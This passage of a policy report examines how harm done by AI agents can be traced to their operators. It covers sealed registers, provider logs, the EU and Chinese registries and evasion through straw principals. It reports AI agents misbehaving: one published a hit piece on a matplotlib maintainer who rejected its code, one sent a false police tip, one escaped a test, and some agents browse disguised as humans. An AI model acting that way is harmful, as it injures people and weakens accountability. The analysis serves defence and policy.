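Victims cannot open the seal either. Defrauded customers have to persuade an authority to start a trace, which may be difficult if their losses are small. He and his colleagues defend this by arguing that any private route to the owner's name would also serve companies that want to profile their customers. That answer is reasonable for fraud but weaker for accidents. The owner of the runaway price-monitoring agent would probably have wanted a call from the company it was overwhelming. A registrar could solve this by forwarding urgent messages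 to owners without revealing their names.

SIC also has considerable power over people it cannot name. All of a person's agents share one pairwise reference, so SIC can group them into a single profile. Giving each agent a different reference would prevent this but make it harder to trace or block several agents at once. SIC can also block every agent a person has registered. Its procedures require a formal request from an authorised government agency, but it is not yet settled which agencies qualify or whether the owner can appeal.

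He and his colleagues combine these objections into the harshest reading they can think of, in which the system amounts to "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". They do not claim to refute it. They answer that the design is defensible only where something credibly constrains the authority that does the tracing.

### Who should be able to open the seal

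A state-held seal is one of three designs that He and colleagues compare.

| Design | Who can reveal the name | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-controlled credentials | The person | The state has no built-in way to open the record | An uncooperative owner can block a lawful trace |
| State-held seal | An authority that compels the agencies | A trace does not need the owner's cooperation | A government can misuse it |
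| Cryptographic threshold | Any *k* of *n* custodians acting together | Mathematics blocks a trace that too few custodians support | Keys are hard to manage, and too few custodians may be available |

With user-controlled credentials, such as the European Union's digital identity wallet, people keep their own credentials and choose which facts to show. He et al. object that an owner can choose to show nothing, and that nobody can approve each disclosure for an agent that makes thousands of decisions. Services could partly meet this objection by refusing to deal with agents that show nothing. But if a fraudster's agent had shown only that its owner was an adult, investigators could not use the wallet to get the owner's name.

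The wallet may also protect users less than the law intends. Under EU law, issuers of these credentials need explicit permission to track how people use them. He and colleagues point out that the current formats put the same issuer signature in every presentation of a credential. An issuer that obtained a copy from a shop could recognise its own signature and work out whose credential it was.

In a threshold scheme, software encrypts the name so that at least *k* of *n* custodians must cooperate to read it. For *k* = 2, the scheme can be drawn as a straight line on a graph. The decryption key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each custodian receives a different point elsewhere on the line. One point reveals nothing about the key, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. Any two points determine the line, and therefore the key. For *k* = 3 the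 curve is a parabola, and in general it is a polynomial of degree *k* − 1. More elaborate versions let the custodians decrypt one record without assembling the key, so a single trace does not open the whole register.

China's system also needs two bodies to act, but it is not a threshold scheme, because it has no mathematical barrier to an improper trace. He and colleagues concede that a threshold scheme would resist abuse better. They chose to divide the task between institutions because the ministry's service already offered anonymous references, while a threshold scheme would have required re-engineering national infrastructure.

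They also worry about running such a scheme for a whole country. Custodians would have to protect and replace keys, and enough of them would have to be available whenever a court needed a name. That availability depends heavily on *k*, the number of custodians required. If five custodians were each independently available 95% of the time, a rule requiring all five would work 77% of the time, while a rule requiring any three would work 99.9% of the time.

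They also object that the state would appoint the custodians anyway. Whether it would depends on the country. A legislature could give shares to two ministries, a court, a data protection regulator and a bar association, and require three of the five to agree. The ministries could not then open a record by themselves, although a government able to coerce the other holders still could.

To choose among the designs, He and colleagues ask whether the people behind agents have more to fear from businesses or from the state. They favour a state-held seal if businesses are the greater threat, and user-controlled credentials if the state is. The answer can also change with how serious the legal consequences of the agents' actions are and how strong the rule of law is. If nobody can show that judges constrain the tracing authority, they advise "do not deploy escrow here".

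This test has only two default answers for three designs, so it never leads to the threshold scheme, even though the authors rate that scheme best against abuse. It also assumes that the same threat dominates for everyone. A small trader may worry most about online platforms while a journalist in the same city worries about the police, but a national register has to serve both.

He and colleagues decline to say whether China passes because, they say, the answer needs a legal analysis outside their expertise. But the test requires whoever wants the seal to show that courts restrain the authority, so leaving the question open does not count as passing.

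The same reasoning applies across borders. He and colleagues argue that a country with strong courts should honour tracing requests from a country without them only if the requests meet the first country's standards. They predict that the agent economy will split between these two groups of countries. Countries do not yet have an agreement to recognise each other's agent identities, so a French victim of an agent registered in China would presumably need the Chinese authorities to carry out the trace.

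### Launch plans and the GB/Z 185-2026 standards

In July 2026, He and colleagues wrote that the system was built, working in internal tests and due to open to the public by the end of September. By early December there was no sign of a launch announcement or usage figures, so it is unclear whether the system has opened.

The team behind the register hoped to publish information after the launch, including the number of agents and owners, at least one candid account of a failure, and how many times authorities had used the tracing mechanism. Government secrecy rules may limit some figures to rough ranges. The team also promised not to treat a low number of traces as a success, because it could mean that few people had registered. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell how long a trace takes or how often one reaches the right person.

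Several other Chinese schemes for identifying agents did become public in 2026, and they are easily confused with this one. The best known is GB/Z 185-2026, a set of seven national standards that the State Administration for Market Regulation announced on June 26. They cover overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, and how agents describe themselves, find each other, interact and use tools. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, cites a state television report that the standards are meant to create a unified identity framework for all AI agents.

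Companies do not have to follow the standards for now. The regulator issued them as guidance, which leaves room for competing technical approaches, according to Securities Times' *智能体互联“国标”发布 将统一身份认证、全程追溯* (2026). More than 50 companies were running pilots in June. A month later, organisers of a conference in Beijing held a ceremony to issue the first identity codes. The total is more than 2,000, according to 蔡's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026).

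The standards set out how companies should write and manage identifiers so that their agents can recognise each other's, whereas SIC's system is a register with a verified person behind each entry and a procedure for revealing the name. He and colleagues do not mention GB/Z 185-2026, and the announcements of the standards do not mention SIC's system. The 2,000 codes are therefore not evidence that anyone uses the sealed register. A code can also make an agent traceable without hiding its owner from businesses.

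The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, is building another network to register agents' identifiers, verify their identities and look up their addresses. Xiamen Daily's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026) reports that a centre in Xiamen began a trial on September 18, following one in Beijing. The network opened to outside applicants in October, according to Securities Times' *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* (2026).

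In November, eleven Chinese government and Party bodies issued rules that come closer to SIC's design (text in Xinhua's *关于印发《分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定》的通知*, 2026). People whom the Ministry of Public Security has verified can voluntarily register a digital identity on a national blockchain network and then obtain credentials that others can check. The categories for registration include individuals, organisations, industrial equipment and goods, but not AI agents. However, users may issue their own credentials authorising someone to handle business for them, which could plausibly extend to an agent. The planning agency that oversees SIC is not among the eleven bodies, so it is uncertain how the two systems will fit together.

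A legal duty to identify agents would be a larger change. Securities Times reported that Zhu Meina, an official at the market regulator, said in June that the regulator would make the identity-code standard mandatory when the time was right. A mandatory code might not have to lead to a verified person, and nobody has said whether registering with SIC would satisfy the requirement. But if the law required people to register their agents through SIC's system, He and colleagues write that they would have to redo their assessment of when a sealed register is appropriate, because it assumes voluntary registration.

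## How many incidents each method can reach

The size of a register is a poor guide to how many incidents it can trace, because the agents that cause harm may be very different from those that are registered. Suppose 1,000 agents are running in a small country and their operators have registered 900 of them. Over a year, 20 of the agents cause one incident each, 12 of them run by careless operators and eight by malicious ones.

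| Operator | Agents that caused incidents | Of those, registered | Share registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| Malicious | 8 | 1 | 13% |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 60% |

The register covers 90% of agents but can resolve only 60% of incidents. More enrolment may not help, because 92 of the 100 unregistered agents harmed nobody. If the government persuaded the operators of those 92 to register them, enrolment would rise to 99.2%, but the register would still resolve 12 of the 20 incidents.

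The share of incidents a register can resolve depends on who causes them. If malicious operators had caused 16 of the 20 incidents, with the same registration rates in each group, the register would have resolved about 28%. It also matters how serious the incidents are. If each malicious incident in the original example did ten times as much damage as a careless one, the incidents resolved through the register would account for 23% of the damage.

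Even 60% is an upper limit, because it assumes that every registered agent showed its ID and that the victim kept it. If three of the 12 registered agents showed no ID, the figure would fall to 45%. Sealing the register changes who can read the names, so it affects coverage only if more people enrol because of the added privacy.

Tracing through provider logs also works only if a provider hosted the model, the logs survive, and the victim has something distinctive to search for. If each condition held in 80% of incidents, independently of the others, investigators could trace about half of all incidents.

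### Maryland's collection of cartridge cases

The US state of Maryland once ran a handgun register with high enrolment and very few results. A gun leaves marks on the metal case of each cartridge it fires, so from 2000 Maryland required manufacturers to supply a test-fired case with every new handgun sold there. The state police photographed these cases, hoping to match them with cases found at crime scenes and identify the gun's buyer.

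In 2004, after the state had spent roughly $2.5 million, the police's own review recommended ending the programme, but the legislature didn't do so until 2015. By then the police had collected more than 300,000 cases at a cost of about $5 million, and the Baltimore Sun reported that they had never solved a crime using the collection. That slightly understates its usefulness, since prosecutors had used a match in a murder trial in 2005, but one conviction is still a poor result for the money spent.

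The register covered new handguns sold in Maryland, but many guns used in crimes are old, stolen, resold or from other states. Even a correct match could lead police to a first buyer who had parted with the gun years before.

The federal firearms agency, ATF, runs the National Integrated Ballistic Information Network, which relies on evidence from investigations rather than advance registration. Police enter images of cartridge cases from crime scenes and seized guns. By the mid-2010s, ATF counted about 2.8 million images and 74,000 confirmed matches, or one match for every 38 images.

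A match usually shows that the same gun was fired at two scenes but not who fired it, so the 74,000 matches can't be counted as solved crimes. Although the federal network was better at finding links, a 2013 evaluation by King and colleagues for the US Justice Department found that matches often reached detectives too late and rarely helped them identify a suspect.

Guns differ from AI agents in several ways, some of which favour registering agents. Maryland's police had to compare images that were merely similar, and the National Research Council advised against a national version in 2008 partly because so many guns would produce near matches. Checking a digital signature, by contrast, gives a definite yes or no. Guns also last for decades, so a register of new sales takes a long time to cover the guns in circulation. Operators replace agents much faster, and one entry for an operator could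 cover thousands of agents.

A register of agents depends on cooperation at the time of the incident as well as at enrolment, because an agent leaves a registered ID only if its software presents one. A gun, by contrast, marks its cartridges whether or not the owner wants it to. Provider logs are closer to those marks, since they are recorded whether or not the user cooperates, and they are more useful than a typical ballistic match because they lead to an account.

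### What the EU database will contain

The European Union's AI Act creates a public database of high-risk AI systems. The "high-risk" category mainly covers sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and policing. The text of the law in Springlex's *Article 49 Registration* requires a company to register itself and its system before putting the system on the market. Public bodies that use these systems must register too, but most private users don't have to.

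Most of the registration information will be public, according to the European Commission's *Article 71*. Only the Commission and certain national authorities can read the sections for uses such as policing and border control. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead, according to the copy of Article 49 published by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy.

The law also requires a company to register a system that falls within one of the listed uses even if the company decides that the system poses no significant risk. In November 2025 the Commission proposed removing this duty, but the attempt failed, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), only shortens the form and calls these registrations "crucial for effective market surveillance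 and public accountability".

That law also made it unclear when the duty to register starts. It postponed the main rules for the listed high-risk uses to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028, but it did not postpone Article 49, which contains the duty. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* therefore lists the duty as formally applicable from August 2, 2026.

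Companies may have to wait to register high-risk systems. A news report quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* found that registration appeared to have slipped to the second half of 2027. Companies also have a plausible argument for waiting, because the rules the EU postponed include those that classify a system as high-risk, and it is hard to register a system as high-risk before those rules apply.

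Some systems may never enter the database. Those already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. Companies and public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to bring systems intended for use by those authorities into compliance.

The Act's general exemptions further reduce the number of incidents that registration can reach. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text, which excludes military and national security uses, systems built solely for scientific research, and testing before a system goes on the market. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but a laboratory test from which an agent escapes was not meant to take place in those conditions. Individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as users. Open-source systems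 are exempt unless they are high-risk, fall under the Act's prohibitions or are subject to its transparency rules.

Even a complete database would cover few of the incidents described so far. The list of high-risk uses does not include the runaway price-monitoring agent or a scam caller. The clinic's booking agent would probably be absent too, unless it also decided which emergency patients to see first. The database would be more useful to someone unfairly rejected by hiring software. That person already knows which employer turned them down and could use the database to find the software's maker.

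### Chinese filings and American inventories

China's filing rules cover more everyday services. Since March 2022, companies have had to file details of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Rules that took effect in August 2023 extended this to generative AI services with the same potential. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, counted 302 generative AI services on file at the end of 2024.

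These filings name the company behind a service but not its customers, so investigators who traced a scam message to a filed chatbot would still need the company's logs to find out who had used it. The generative AI rules also exclude systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, which leaves out internal tests and most private agents. Nobody publishes a count of services that should have filed and did not, so the number of filings cannot show how complete the register is.

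The United States has no general register of private AI systems, but its federal agencies must publish inventories of their own uses. A 2020 executive order introduced this requirement, with exemptions that include national security systems. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that 20 of 23 agencies had reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses. Fifteen of the 20 inventories contained incomplete or inaccurate data.

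A register can include systems it shouldn't as well as omit ones it should. In a 2024 review, the GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security had listed two uses of AI for cybersecurity, one of which was not AI. Agencies were describing systems they ran, and had no reason to hide most of them, but still got many entries wrong. A register that relied on hobbyists and small businesses to describe their agents would probably be less accurate.

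The EU, Chinese and American registers are not known to have helped identify who was behind any AI incident. This is unsurprising for the EU database, given the delay. The other two record services and uses, but an investigator usually needs to identify the particular agent or account. The Chinese filings could still save investigators time by giving them a company to contact, and this might happen without anyone publicising it.

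### How many agents say what they are

Registration is of little use to a victim if the agent never identifies itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, is the most detailed survey, but it covers products rather than incidents. It documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, including chat assistants, browser agents and tools that businesses use to build their own agents.

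They looked for several forms of identification, which provide very different evidence:

| Practice | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| Published, stable browser labels and internet addresses that a website can check | 7 |
| Browser labels like Chrome's, with home or local internet addresses | 6 |
| Watermarks on generated media | 3 |
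| A digital signature on each web request | 1 |

A browser label is a line of text that a program sends to a website to describe itself. Any program can copy one, so the label is useful only if the website can check that the request came from an address the company has published. Signing requests makes imitation much harder, but only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent did this.

But even that signature identifies only a product, so it would lead a website to OpenAI, which would then have to find the customer in its own records. None of the practices in the table gives the website the verified identity of a legal person, so the best current form of self-identification only helps the website find the right provider.

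Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and correspondence with the companies, and did not test what the agents sent. An agent with no documented disclosure might disclose in practice, and a company that publishes labels for some of its traffic may leave the rest unlabelled. The researchers cite Cloudflare's finding that Perplexity, an AI search company, published labels for two of its programs but also used undeclared crawlers with generic labels to get round websites' blocks.

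Some companies object to making their agents look different from people. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for someone works "just like a human assistant". Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Browser Use, another company in the index, advertises that its agent can bypass anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Many businesses build agents on other companies' platforms, which leave them to decide whether to tell people that they are dealing with an agent.

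DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis* gives a similar picture, reporting that 80% of agents fail to identify themselves properly and 80% of websites fail to check. DataDome sells bot detection, so it has an interest in reporting high figures. The second figure is still relevant, because an ID does nothing at a website that neither checks nor records it.

These surveys count products, so a rarely used agent can count as much as ChatGPT Agent. Nobody has measured what share of agents were identifying themselves when they caused harm. The index also leaves out internal company systems and agents that only a programmer could set up, both of which have already produced serious incidents.

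Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. An investigator trying to trace an unidentified agent could therefore check many of the most likely sources by asking OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the cloud companies that host their models to search their logs. Nine of the agents let customers choose among providers, so an investigator who knows the product may still not know whose logs to search. The sample also covers only popular products, and harmful agents may use other models.

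### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack, according to Shambaugh's own account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog. The operator called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, and denied telling it to attack anyone. Most of the operator's messages to the agent were five to ten words long.

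The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, inside an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

The operator's statement appeared on the agent's own blog, which is good evidence that its writer controlled the agent's accounts but does not prove the rest of the statement. The operator could have invented the instructions they published, and Shambaugh had no record of the agent's activity outside GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers share their code.

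Even the first step, tracing the act to an agent, was uncertain. Shambaugh put the probability that the agent wrote the attack on its own at 75%, that the operator directed or approved it at 20%, and that a person was pretending to be an AI at 5%. In favour of the agent, he noted that the proposal, the attack and a later apology all came within 59 hours of continuous activity, and that the long posts followed one another too quickly for a person to have written them. The operator's statement also used curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts used straight ones.

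Nobody has publicly named the operator. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and demographic but withheld them because he did not want to start a witch hunt. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, lists both the deployer and the language model as unknown.

Shambaugh still got some of what attribution is supposed to provide. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive. He needed a way to reach the operator but not their name, although a defamation claim would need a legal person to sue. The operator had let the agent run for six days after the attack, however, and Shambaugh could contact them only because they chose to come forward.

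A register would have helped only if the operator had enrolled the agent and GitHub had recorded its ID, and nothing suggests that either happened. A log search looks more promising. Investigators could have searched for Shambaugh's comments, which were distinctive and which the agent had presumably passed to a model, or for the attack, which ran to about 1,100 words. If a hosted model wrote the attack, the model's provider probably had a copy linked to an account. Switching providers would have forced investigators to ask several companies, but it would not have deleted the copy.

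The search would have needed a narrow time window ending when the post was published, because many readers may have pasted the post into chatbots once the story spread, and their sessions would also match. There is no sign that anyone asked a provider to search, or sought a court order for GitHub's account records. The incident may therefore have been traceable, although nobody fully traced it.

### Gaps in registers and logs

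Registers and provider logs have different gaps, so one method may reach an incident that the other cannot.

| Situation | Register | Provider logs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted open-weight model | Works if the operator enrolled and the agent showed its ID | No provider log exists |
| Internal test | The system is often exempt or not yet registered | The developer may have full logs but not know of the harm |
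| Foreign operator | The entry may be in another country's register, or nowhere | Works if the provider cooperates, wherever the operator is |
| Deleted logs | Works if the victim kept the agent's ID | The session is lost |
| Agent in the user's own browser | The service may see no sign of an agent | Works if the provider hosts the model and the text is distinctive |

The clearest gap in log tracing is agents that run entirely on the operator's machines, which Chocron and colleagues exclude from their method. A register can include these agents, since an operator can enrol an agent wherever its model runs. But Hadfield and colleagues, who favour registration, worry about AIs with no human principal that might try to run on poorly monitored computers. Such an agent would have no one to register it and no provider to log it, so investigators would have to start with the computer's owner.

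Internal tests, such as the one behind the Hugging Face intrusion, happen before there is a product to register. A register could list the developer's testing programme instead of each model, along with an emergency contact. The victim would still need some reason to connect the attack with that developer.

National registers have limited reach over operators abroad. The EU's Act applies to foreign companies if people use their system's output in the EU, but a fraudster overseas can still ignore it. Provider logs depend less on the operator's country, because an operator can rent a model from a company in another country. The logs help a victim whose own authorities can deal with the provider, but do little if the provider is in a country that refuses to cooperate.

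Deleting logs matters more the longer harm goes unnoticed. Anthropic found its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police after 72 days. A provider that kept logs for 30 days would have deleted its record of the session six weeks earlier. A register entry can outlast the logs, but only the receiving service can connect it to the act, and only if it kept the ID it received. A website that deletes its own records after a month would have lost the ID before an incident like this was found.

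Agents that work inside a person's own browser or app create a less obvious gap. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, explains that a service may receive the same cookies, account details and device signals from an agent as it would from the customer. Software that looks for unusual behaviour may sometimes flag possible automation, but it cannot reliably establish what the customer authorised. Loosemore therefore advises services to treat a logged-in session as evidence of who controls the account, not as proof that a person clicked the button.

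In such cases the service may already know the customer's name. If an agent cancels the wrong insurance policy, the insurer can see whose account it used but has no evidence that an agent did it. The service may blame the customer, assuming the cancellation was deliberate, while the fault in the agent goes unreported and affects other people. Loosemore proposes safeguards on the action itself, such as spending caps, a fresh confirmation before anything irreversible, and a receipt. These protect the customer even when the service cannot detect the agent, and a receipt might alert the customer while the relevant logs still exist.

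Combining methods is worthwhile only if they reach different incidents. In the example of 20 incidents, suppose that provider logs could also resolve 12. A country with both methods would still resolve only 60% if these were the same 12 that the register resolved, but it would resolve all 20 if they included the eight that the register missed. The second method's success rate on the incidents that the first leaves unresolved is therefore more informative than its overall success rate. In this example, most of those unresolved incidents involve malicious operators.

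No government publishes figures that would allow this calculation for real incidents. The AI Incident Database could support a rough estimate, since its entries name the alleged deployer or list the deployer as unknown. Someone could count the entries with unknown deployers and assess which method might have identified each one. The result would probably be too optimistic, because the database depends on public reports, and people who never realise that an agent harmed them will not report it.

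## Who would evade each method, and at what cost

A register or log search that traces many incidents may trace far fewer once operators try to evade it. How hard they try depends on what they stand to gain, what they risk if they are traced, and how much money or effort hiding takes.

### When the threat of tracing deters

Suppose a fraudster's agent would earn $10,000, and punishment would cost the fraudster $40,000. If investigators have a 40% chance of tracing and punishing the fraudster, the expected penalty is 0.4 × $40,000, or $16,000. That is more than the fraud would earn, so a fraudster who compares the two amounts will not commit it. The expected penalty would equal the earnings if the chance were 25%.

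Now suppose the fraudster can spend $2,000 on evasion that cuts the chance of punishment to 10%. The expected penalty falls to $4,000, leaving an expected profit of $4,000 after the cost of evasion. Deterring the fraud again would require evasion to cost at least $6,000 or to leave at least a 20% chance of punishment. A method's success rate against people who aren't hiding is therefore little evidence of whether it deters people who are.

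The chance of a lawsuit affects how careful operators are, even when they are merely careless and don't plan to harm anyone. Suppose a $300 safeguard would halve a 1% chance that an agent does $100,000 of damage. It prevents $500 of expected damage, so it is worth buying. But if victims can trace only 40% of incidents, the safeguard saves the operator just $200 in expected liability, and an operator who thinks only about money will skip it. A court could multiply damages by 2.5 to make up for the untraced cases, but a small operator probably couldn't pay $250,000.

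Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared lawsuits with safety rules that apply in advance. The choice between them depends on whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, how likely they are to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Operators usually know more about their own agents than a regulator does, which favours lawsuits. But an agent can do more damage than its owner can pay for, and many victims will never find a defendant, which favours advance rules.

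A register is not quite regulation in this sense, because registering an agent doesn't oblige anyone to run it safely. It mainly makes lawsuits harder to escape. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally best for society. The model is about accidents, so it supports using both for careless operators more than for fraudsters.

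### How better attribution can backfire

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) finds that better evidence about who carried out an attack can lead to more attacks. In its model, one defender faces several potential attackers. The defender sees imperfect evidence and retaliates only if it is confident enough that a particular attacker is guilty. It can miss an attack, blame the wrong attacker or react to an attack that never happened.

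The table lists the changes they examine, with examples of how each might arise with AI agents.

| Change in the evidence | Effect on deterrence | Possible example with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Always helps | A website stops mistaking busy shopping days for agent attacks |
| More attacks detected, with the attacker always identifiable | Always helps | A service starts recording signed agent IDs that it used to ignore |
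| More attacks detected, and identification works as well as before | Always helps | Victims notice more incidents and can trace the extra ones equally well |
| Attacks go undetected instead of pointing to the wrong party | Always helps | A provider discards weak matches that would mostly implicate other customers |
| More attacks detected, but the attackers are hard to identify | Can hurt | New monitoring reveals many incidents that look like someone else's work |
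| Sharper evidence where the old evidence already led to punishment | Can hurt | Investigators stop suspecting a provider whenever its watermark is missing |

Surprisingly, a better way to identify one attacker can make attacks more likely. Baliga and his co-authors imagine that the United States is willing to retaliate against attacks from North Korean servers. It then discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. An attack from the same servers without the snippet now looks less like North Korea's work, so the United States hesitates to retaliate. With the numbers in their example, the chance of an attack rises from 25% to 33%.

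In this model, if one attacker attacks more often, the defender also suspects the others less, so they attack more often too. An attacker can exploit this by imitating someone notorious. American authorities say Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. A fraudster could similarly benefit from using an AI agent that seems to run on a model investigators already associate with fraud.

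Unlike the defender in this model, courts apply a standard of proof fixed in advance. That may help, since Baliga and colleagues find that a defender deters more attacks if it can commit to a policy beforehand, although the best policy may be to punish less when the evidence is ambiguous. The model also assumes that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) studies a defender who can advertise its ability to retaliate, and finds that even noisy signals sometimes deter an attacker. Providers might therefore discourage some misuse by announcing that they can trace accounts, without revealing exactly how well.

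### False entries and straw principals in registers

The easiest way to evade a voluntary register is not to enrol. If a service requires registration, an operator can still invent an identity or use someone else's.

Mobile phones provide the longest record of how people respond to registration requirements. More than 150 countries require buyers of prepaid SIM cards to register them. Registration is easier to enforce for phones than for AI agents, because a phone network can disconnect any unregistered card, while a website often cannot detect that a visitor is an agent.

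Mexico introduced its register in 2009 to combat kidnapping and telephone extortion. People could register by text message with a name and an identity number, and some protested by registering their phones in the name of the president, Felipe Calderón. According to the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, Mexico repealed the scheme three years later, after an assessment found that it had not helped prevent, investigate or prosecute these crimes. The GSMA also reported in 2016 that there was no empirical evidence that SIM registration directly reduces crime. The GSMA has an interest in that conclusion because its members have to pay for registration, but Mexico's experience supports the conclusion.

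Mexico nonetheless tried to create a second register, which would have included biometric data, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 2022. A new requirement to link phone numbers to an official identity took effect in January 2026.

The Philippines made SIM card registration compulsory in 2022. The following year, investigators told a Senate hearing that they had registered SIM cards using identity documents with a picture of a monkey. An agent register that accepts uploaded documents without checking them against official records would have the same weakness.

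Better checks can stop people from inventing identities, but not from paying someone else to register in their place as a straw principal. The straw principal's documents are genuine and their face matches, so a trace works as designed but leads to the wrong person.

Banks already have this problem with money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. In 2023, Europol reported that an international operation had identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters, or about 23 for each recruiter. The ratio suggests that investigators who identify an account holder often still have to find the recruiter, though it doesn't mean that most recruiters escaped, because one recruiter can use many mules.

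Even biometric checks have not prevented people from selling identities. The Worldcoin project scans people's irises to prove that they are unique human beings. In 2023, CoinDesk and other outlets reported that sellers in China were offering Worldcoin accounts for $30 or less. The sellers had reportedly obtained them from people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. The iris scan showed that a real person had enrolled, but not who controlled the account afterwards.

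Ordinary verified accounts are much cheaper. Dek and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, writing in *Science* in December 2025, tracked what sellers charge to verify a fake account by text message. The average price was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only 26 cents in the United States and 8 cents in Russia. Japan, Australia and Russia all require identification for SIM cards, while the United States has no general requirement, so a registration law alone doesn't make fake accounts expensive. Enforcement and the price of SIM cards probably matter too.

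The rules of an agent register also affect how much a straw principal is worth. A straw who charges $200 adds $200 to the cost of each agent if a person may register only one, as in Estonia's draft law, but only $2 if a person may register 100. China's system verifies a person once, however many agents they register later, so straws could be good value there. But the authorities can block all of a person's agents at once, so a fraudster who puts 100 agents in one name could lose them all.

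A straw registrant may also identify the person who paid them. This is more likely if the two have met, and much less likely if they dealt anonymously online from different countries.

### Why lawful operators may also hide

Some operators with nothing illegal to hide also have reasons not to identify their agents, because a website can block an agent that identifies itself, charge it for access or show it different offers. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, the AI search company, is an example.

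In October 2025, a lawyer for Amazon told Perplexity that it had "persistently refused to operate transparently" in Amazon's store (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon then sued, alleging that the Assistant, an agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, entered customers' password-protected accounts to shop for them without identifying itself as an AI agent. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermines its advertising and upselling (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026).

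On March 9, 2026, Amazon won a preliminary injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court put it on hold and then overturned it on August 4. The court held that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. The agent sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity, which sends back instructions (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under the federal and California computer crime laws it relied on.

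Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the ruling leaves open claims for breach of Amazon's terms of service, and that a court might treat an agent differently if it had more autonomy or if its developer's servers contacted a website directly. On September 10, the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep the agent out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case returned to the district court without a final decision on the merits. On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

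Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the previous evening. It objected that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

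Amazon is therefore asking for both identification and the right to refuse. An operator might readily accept identification if it did not make refusal so easy. Amazon recognised Muse anyway, but recognising undeclared agents takes work that a website avoids when agents declare themselves. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the court that granted the injunction accepted that Amazon had spent well over $5,000 responding to Comet, including staff time on tools to detect and block it.

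Agents that identify themselves may not be treated better, either. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, although OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, at least, signs its web requests. Whether stores will charge agents for access is also unclear. Bishop's *Amazon’s fight with Meta* (2026) includes how money will change hands in its list of questions the dispute leaves open.

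Journalists and researchers may have better reasons not to identify their tools, since a platform under investigation could block a tool it recognized or show it unrepresentative results. The Knight Institute and two civil liberties groups warned the appeals court in *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) that Amazon's reading of the computer crime laws would discourage journalism and research in the public interest.

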